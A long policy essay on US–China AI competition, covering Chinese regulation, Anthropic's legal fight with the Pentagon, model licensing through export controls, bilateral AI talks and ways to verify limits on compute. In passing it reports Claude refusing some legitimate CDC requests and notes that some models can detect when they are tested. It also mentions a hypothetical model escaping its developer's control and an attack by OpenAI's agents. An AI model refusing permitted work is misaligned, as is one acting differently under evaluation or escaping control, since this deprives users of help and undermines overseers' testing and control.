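Chinese investment fell by 55% between 2021 and 2023, while American investment rose by 27%. The crackdown was probably one cause, but China also faced strict Covid lockdowns, a property slump and American chip controls during those years. In 2023, Washington also announced limits on American investment in Chinese AI. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much each factor contributed, and much of the later change in the ratio between American and Chinese investment comes from the American boom after ChatGPT.

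The crackdown did not stop China from building good models. Alibaba survived it to become one of the country's leading AI developers, and Xi publicly made peace with Ma and other entrepreneurs in February 2025. But investors had learned that the state could destroy much of a company's value within days, with no independent court to appeal to. The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that Chinese regulators tend to hold back until the top leaders show alarm, then go too far, and ease off once the damage is obvious. If she is right, a serious AI accident in China could lead to a much harsher reaction than the present rules suggest.

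### Can regulation and speed coexist?

Chinese models have come within months of the American frontier since China's 2023 AI rules took effect, so a system of government approval does not necessarily cripple an AI industry. China has safeguards too, so America cannot justify dropping its own by claiming that China has none.

China's rules mostly leave frontier development alone, so its progress doesn't show that every kind of regulation is compatible with speed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that China imposes only "modest requirements" on the general-purpose models underneath its chatbots. Beijing has never required a lab to pass a test for biological weapons or loss of control before continuing to train a model or using it internally. Amodei's proposal to test for dangerous abilities and block models that fail is stricter than anything Chinese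 labs have faced.

No one can tell how close Chinese labs would be to American ones without China's rules. The chip shortage has probably slowed them far more than registration has. As followers, they can also make up some lost time by copying, which a leader under the same rules couldn't do.

Lu thinks Beijing treated the safety of frontier models as a distant problem while its labs were far behind, and takes it more seriously now that they are close. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the same forum, expects more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. If that happens, Chinese labs might have to wait for test results on hacking and weapons risks before each major release. The effect on their speed would be much better evidence about the rules Americans are debating than the chatbot registry is.

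## Do limits on government power over AI weaken the United States?

Limits on how the American government may use AI have done the country little visible harm so far. The armed forces used Anthropic's models for more than a year under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control, and there is no public evidence that those terms stopped a military operation. The Pentagon probably lost more in 2026 than it had under the terms, when it began removing the models from its systems because Anthropic would not change them. A limit on autonomous weapons could still matter a great deal in a war with China.

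### What restraint could cost

China has no independent court or legislature that can stop its army from using a weapon. If the United States alone forbids a weapon, its soldiers may have to face it without having it themselves.

The disadvantage would be greatest where speed matters most. If a person must approve every target and each approval takes 20 seconds, ten people can approve 1,800 targets an hour. If an enemy sends 5,000 drones in that hour, most will get through unless the defences can fire without approval. Jamming causes a similar problem, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator can't receive approval.

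Mass surveillance of Americans would do much less to help the United States beat China. Its main security use would be finding spies and terrorists, who are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag innocent people. If there were 1,000 of them among 260 million adults, an AI system that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent people would flag about 261,000 people. Fewer than 0.4% of those flagged would be spies or terrorists.

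After the attacks of September 11th 2001, the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection a year later. AI could learn more from such records than the agency did, but it would also reveal more about people who are not suspects.

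Supporters of limits argue that a country could win the AI race and still lose what it was trying to protect. Many Americans fear a Chinese lead because China's government monitors its people and is accountable to no one. If Washington took the same powers to win, those Americans would have less reason to care who won. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called for firm limits on abuses by democracies, to prevent what he called "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

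Democracies have taken such powers for an emergency and given them up afterwards, but that depends on voters knowing about the powers. Most Americans learned of the phone records programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, leaked documents about it.

The strength of the two arguments therefore depends on how AI is used. Autonomous weapons could be an advantage against a foreign army, and Amodei accepts that democracies may need them for that. He would ban their use at home, where a government could turn them on its own citizens. Domestic surveillance adds little military strength and is a much greater danger to democracy.

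### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still cleared Anthropic for top secret work and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

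That autumn, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models might resolve the concern about reliability, but they would make the concern about surveillance more serious.

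On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) describes as typically reserved for companies from countries America views as adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

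Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The following week he formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

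### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The laws involved are similar, but they define a supply chain risk differently, in ways that helped the government in the case Anthropic lost.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" an information technology product |
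| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that § 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, even though the designation treated Anthropic as a suspected saboteur.

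Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation. He took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

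The judges also disagreed about how dangerous Claude's restrictions were. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and Lin noted that officials and their contractors test each new model first. Katsas was worried about the next model, which the Pentagon will soon need because AI changes so fast. His worry is reasonable, because some models can detect when someone is testing them. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was inherently no riskier than other models of its kind.

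Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and so may defence contractors in their other business. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

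### Should a supplier decide what the army may do?

The government's best argument is the democratic one that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier the armed forces depend on "reserves control over lawful military uses".

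As an example, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon should call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under attack should not have to call a software company, though Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility.

A seller's terms are not much of a veto if the buyer can go to a competitor, and the Pentagon could have bought another model, as Anthropic's lawyer said in court. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, and Lin's ruling leaves the government free to end its contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

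Limiting AI to "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and the law has gaps. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Amodei wants Congress to close this gap because AI can combine such records into a detailed picture of a person's life. In 2024 the House passed a bill to restrict these purchases, but it never became law. The main American limit on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A defence secretary can rewrite this directive without asking Congress.

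Government lawyers also get to decide first what the law allows, sometimes in secret. The phone records programme had run for years before a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. A supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had no contractual reason to object.

The government is right that private companies should not set these limits, if only because they do not maintain them well. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. When a company that refuses loses the contract to a rival, suppliers have a reason to ask for fewer limits, much as AI companies have a reason to cut safety when they race.

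A law would bind every supplier and every defence secretary. It might also do little to weaken the military, since the Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei would go further and require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders as well as commanders, perhaps by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. The switch would be hard to use in a fast battle, but it could matter if a president ordered such weapons into an American city.

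### Did the limits slow the armed forces?

Nobody has published a measurement of how much legal or contractual limits slow military AI, and the Pentagon keeps many of its failures secret. Court papers provide some evidence, most of it from one side. Anthropic said it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the argument over terms. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities".

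The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked government users' requests. In one case, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Such refusals are a real drawback, like those that led Hugging Face to use a Chinese model after it was hacked. But the CDC's problem came from safeguards against misuse by the public, not from the limits on surveillance or weapons.

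The other incident involved a military operation overseas. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon contractor about Claude's role in it, and officials took this as a sign that the company might interfere. Amodei told them that Anthropic had no objection, and the government did not identify anything the company had done to stop Claude's use. The limits created doubt in this case, which can be harmful in war, but they don't seem to have blocked anything.

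Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that people made the final decisions. Human control evidently did not prevent the military from using AI in a war. But Iran is much weaker than China, and a war over Taiwan could leave people far less time to decide.

Lin also noted that the government had shown no harm from the five months in which her earlier order suspended the § 3252 designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude during most of that time, which makes the lack of demonstrated harm weaker evidence.

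Ordinary bureaucracy has caused longer delays. Vetting Anthropic for top secret clearance took 18 months, three times the upper estimate of America's present lead over China. In March the Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, although the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model soon afterwards. The ban on Claude also causes delay, because replacing a working system takes time, and it leaves the Pentagon with one fewer supplier at the frontier.

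Anthropic warns in its petition that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Some may avoid military work as a result, and others may comply. Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's edge in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. That is plausible if engineers and allies prefer companies that set limits, but it is as hard to measure as the government's claim that limits weaken the army.

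### Licensing without a licensing law

Without a new law, the government also gained power over which models companies may release. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

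A limit on exporting an AI model can become a limit on releasing it, because export controls may cover giving technology to foreigners inside the United States as well as sending it abroad, and a company that sells online access to millions of people can't easily check who they all are. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

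The withdrawal lasted 19 days, almost four times the delay that Scott Alexander's estimate implies for state safety laws. It probably reduced America's lead by less than that comparison suggests, because Anthropic could continue its research and Google and OpenAI could still sell their models while customers lost access to only two. The 30-day reviews could cause a longer delay if finished models have to wait for them, but not if officials test each model while its developer prepares the launch.

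Congress, the courts and the public had little say in any of this. Congress had passed no law stating which models the government could hold back, for what reasons, or for how long. The 2018 export control law exempts such decisions from the usual public comment requirements and court review, although a company can still challenge a decision as unconstitutional. In November The Information reported that officials would not disclose how the testing worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the June withdrawal prevented a serious danger, or whether a company on better terms with the president would have been treated the same way.

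The Pentagon's case against Anthropic got much more scrutiny. The supply chain laws required written reasons and let the company challenge them. Because Anthropic sued, the public could read Michael's memo and see the government's explanation change. Officials first said Anthropic might switch off Claude during an operation, then argued that it might tamper with a later version.

### Would a law be faster?

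A clear law could slow the average release more than official discretion does and still be better for developers. Suppose a law delays every new model by 14 days, while officials with discretion would delay one model in five by 60 days and the rest not at all. The average delay under discretion is shorter, at 12 days, but nobody knows in advance which models officials will delay, so a company that must promise its customers a date has to allow for 60 days.

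Discretion has advantages when a model does something nobody expected. Officials can act within hours and reverse a decision just as quickly. A law can also focus on the wrong dangers. Amodei says that with a fixed list of safety requirements, a company could easily put 95% of its effort into items that turn out to matter little, while the list misses some of the biggest risks.

He still wants a law that lets the government block dangerous models, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His company has an interest in that protection, though OpenAI or xAI might need it under a different president. Congress could, for example, let the Commerce Department withdraw a model immediately but require it to persuade a court within 14 days that the withdrawal is justified. Anthropic's case would then have reached a judge five days before the June withdrawal ended.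 Judges might well defer to the government on national security, as Katsas did, but officials would at least have had to give their reasons.

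## Can the two countries agree on limits?

If the United States and China both slowed down, each could be more careful without falling behind the other. But a binding limit looks unlikely soon. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither agreed to build or release anything more slowly. They also have no tested way to verify compliance with most of the limits researchers have proposed.

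### The September summit

US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold new talks on AI. Former US officials supported the idea, partly because talks could reveal Beijing's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

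The two countries held their first AI dialogue in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it was part of the eighth round of trade talks. According to 华尔街见闻's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session. Both men are senior enough to get things done, but holding the dialogue within trade talks puts AI safety on the same agenda as tariffs, so a trade dispute could delay progress on safety.

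After the summit, each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council announced the same two things but promised the exchange "in November 2026". It also called the technology AI, although the White House had said that both leaders would use Trump's new name for it.

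Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

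In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a more specific agreement, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. A similar agreement on AI could cover, for example, a model that escapes its developer's control or attacks computers in the other country. Nobody outside the two governments can currently say whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would have required a warning.

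A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. The two sides addressed this problem separately at the September summit, where they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

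During the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days later he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Xi sounded more willing. He told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China's account of the talks, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). But a country can oppose misuse without slowing its own research, so Xi's offer would have required little of China.

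### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set modest expectations for the next summit. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue he described involved no commitment to slow AI development.

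Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reports that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" came from Trump, who told NBC that both leaders thought guardrails were good to have. According to BigGo Finance, he added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. The same day, he said he opposed "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" and would not allow them.

China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi proposed that the countries coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not record Trump's answer or mention guardrails. It lists one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

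The understanding on military AI has a similar weakness. Bessent announced it in a television interview the next day, and China's account of the meeting doesn't mention it. According to AsiaOne, he said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own targets in a war people had already started would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower but firmer, because both governments published it.

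It is also unclear whether officials have held another session of the dialogue since the one in New York in September, the only one that either government has clearly confirmed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had announced a round for November, but neither government appears to have reported one by early December. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen.

### What could a binding agreement limit?

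Both countries could keep every promise they made in 2026 without changing any training run. A binding limit would have to cover something that affects how fast AI improves or who can use it. The main candidates are training compute, automated research and model release.

A cap on training compute is the easiest limit to define. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of that size would take about 32,000 of them three months. With cooling, they would draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

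But such a limit would weaken every year. If better methods made each operation three times as useful annually, then after two years a run just under the limit would achieve what would originally have taken nine times as much compute. The treaty could lower the limit each year, but then inspectors would have to find ever smaller data centres. A developer could also spread a run across several sites or use fewer chips for longer.

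Limiting automated research would deal more directly with recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants a law to prevent. But there is no agreed way to measure how much research is automated. Counting the code that AI writes would be misleading, since a person may have made all the important decisions. A cap on the compute a company uses for research, as in Gan's model, is easier to express as a number. However, inspectors would have to distinguish research from work for customers, which runs on the same chips.

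A limit on release is the easiest to check because a release is public. The two governments could, for example, ban companies from publishing the weights of models that can carry out complete cyberattacks. China already controls which chatbots its public can use, and the US government has shown that it can make a company withdraw a model. A limit on release would reduce misuse but do little about a race inside the labs, where a company could keep using a model it was not allowed to release.

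### Which limits could they verify?

Each country can already check some things without the other's help, but the methods that would reveal the most about what a lab is doing are the least developed.

| Method | What it could show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Available now |
| Tests of released models | What a model can do | Available now, especially for open-weight models |
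| Location checks on chips | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has developed optional software |
| Inspections of data centres | How many chips a site has | Possible, but no US–China agreement allows them |
| Training records from chips | Whether a run matches what the developer declared | Mostly research proposals |
| Evaluators inside companies | How a lab trains and uses its models | Beginning at Anthropic, with no exchange between the rivals |

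Timing a chip's reply to a message can show roughly where the chip is. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a message and gets the chip's reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the reply, which would make the chip seem farther away, but couldn't make it seem closer. Each chip must hold a secret key that nobody can copy, because otherwise another machine could answer in its place. The method can't show who is using the chip over the internet or what for, and it would not cover Huawei's chips unless Huawei took part.

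Inspectors would need records to find out what chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's account of the training run.

The sample could be fairly small. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of *n* chips included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Inspectors who sampled 300 chips would catch the developer about 95% of the time, whether the site had 30,000 chips or 300,000. But the system would need chips that owners couldn't tamper with, and it couldn't detect a run at a site the inspectors didn't know about. Chips already in use would need new software or replacement.

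Both countries already let international inspectors into commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they ratified in 1997. The inspectors follow rules that protect trade secrets. This is a good precedent for counting chips in a private data centre, but a poor one for checking how a company uses them. Inspectors can analyse a chemical sample, but they can't tell by looking at a server whether it is training a model or answering customers.

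Evaluators who work inside a company could see much more, but they could also learn how it trains its models. American officials are trying to keep those methods from China, so they would be very unlikely to give Chinese evaluators an employee's access to Anthropic. Beijing would have the same objection to Americans at DeepSeek. Each country could use its own evaluators, but then the other would have to trust them. Evaluators from a third country might be more acceptable, though either side could suspect them of passing on secrets.

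Tests of released models avoid most of these problems. For instance, CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own computers. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the best American models, whose weights are private, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. An agreement that relied on such tests would make Chinese labs much easier to check than American ones, unless Washington arranged access for Chinese testers.

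### What happens if one side cheats?

Slow detection would be less dangerous for America than for China, at least at first. Suppose both countries agree to develop AI at a fraction *v* of their normal pace, and one secretly continues at full speed for *t* months. It gains (1 − *v*) × *t* months of progress. If the agreed pace were half speed, a country that cheated for six months would gain three. Given an American lead of four to six months, China would still be behind after cheating this way, while America would extend its lead to between seven and nine months. China therefore has more reason to insist on quick detection. If AI began to speed up its own development sharply, a three-month gain could be too much for either country to risk.

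If one country cheats, the other can stop complying too, but it can resume the restricted work quickly only if it has kept its researchers and data centres ready, and it still won't get the lost months back. America could also threaten to cut off China's supply of chips, although that threat is weaker if it has already restricted them. A treaty could allow milder penalties, such as extra inspections, for small or disputed violations.

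Mistaken accusations are also a danger. If monitoring had a 2% chance of producing a serious false alarm each month, the chance of at least one over three years would be about 52%. The two countries would need a forum to examine the evidence before either resumed racing. The New START nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026, gave America and Russia a joint commission for questions about compliance. Neither the United States nor China has published plans for an equivalent in AI.

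### Would a bigger lead bring China to an agreement?

Bessent credits the American lead for China's willingness to talk, and Anthropic also wants democracies to bargain from strength. This makes some sense, because a country that expects to lose a race has more to gain from a limit, and a country short of chips might accept inspections in return for more.

Many Chinese experts see the same policy as containment. A limit that slowed both countries equally would leave America in front, which is the outcome Xin Qiang warned about. Beijing might also distrust the methods used to verify a limit. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese regulators saw location reporting as a way to spy on them, though an American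 might consider it a way to build trust.

Beijing has also cut off safety talks over other disputes. It suspended several military exchanges in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to the island. It could suspend the AI dialogue too if it objected as strongly to new chip restrictions.

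Washington announced its latest restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. This is evidence against the claim that chip controls make talks impossible. But the restrictions did not obviously help either, since China's account of the summit contains no new commitment on AI. The leaders were also discussing tariffs, Taiwan and Iran, so we can't tell from three summits how much the chip policy mattered.

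Chips give America leverage only if it is willing to trade them for something. After Shenzhen, Bessent talked about ensuring that restrictions were in place, not about the terms on which America might lift them. China must also want what America has to offer. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy with a licence, because the Chinese were trying to build their own. Access to rented computing power abroad may give America more leverage, since people close to Moonshot expect losing it to slow the company a great deal.

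Although a larger American lead makes China keener to sign a deal, it could make America less interested in one. In Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, if the lead raised the value to America of racing alone from 2 to 8, America would need a 33% chance of Chinese restraint, instead of 11%, before holding back made sense. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails fits this, because his stated reason was to protect American leadership.

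As a compromise, America could rent or sell more chips to Chinese companies, but only for data centres subject to location checks and inspections. China would gain compute, and both sides would gain experience with verification before relying on it for anything more important. But America's advantage in compute would shrink, and China would depend more on American hardware that its regulators say they distrust. Neither government has publicly proposed such a deal.

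### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other countries have tried to make progress without waiting for the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

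The companies' signatures may matter more than those of the six governments. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models, so if they keep their promise, other countries could learn of a dangerous incident without an intergovernmental channel. But each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate, and the Paris Call can't stop a company from abandoning its promise.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

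Washington will be hard to persuade to accept limits. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that America rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Trump was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation when he met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

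China supports global institutions more than the United States does, and in 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. This support earns it goodwill among countries that resent American dominance, and so far it has not required China to accept foreign inspectors in its labs. Both powers can veto binding Security Council decisions, and the General Assembly can only make recommendations, so a UN framework would bind them only if they agreed to it.

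The UN could still do useful technical work, such as having experts from other countries draft a definition of a serious AI incident. The American and Chinese governments have yet to publish one for their own channel, and either might find it easier to accept a definition from a third party than one from its rival.
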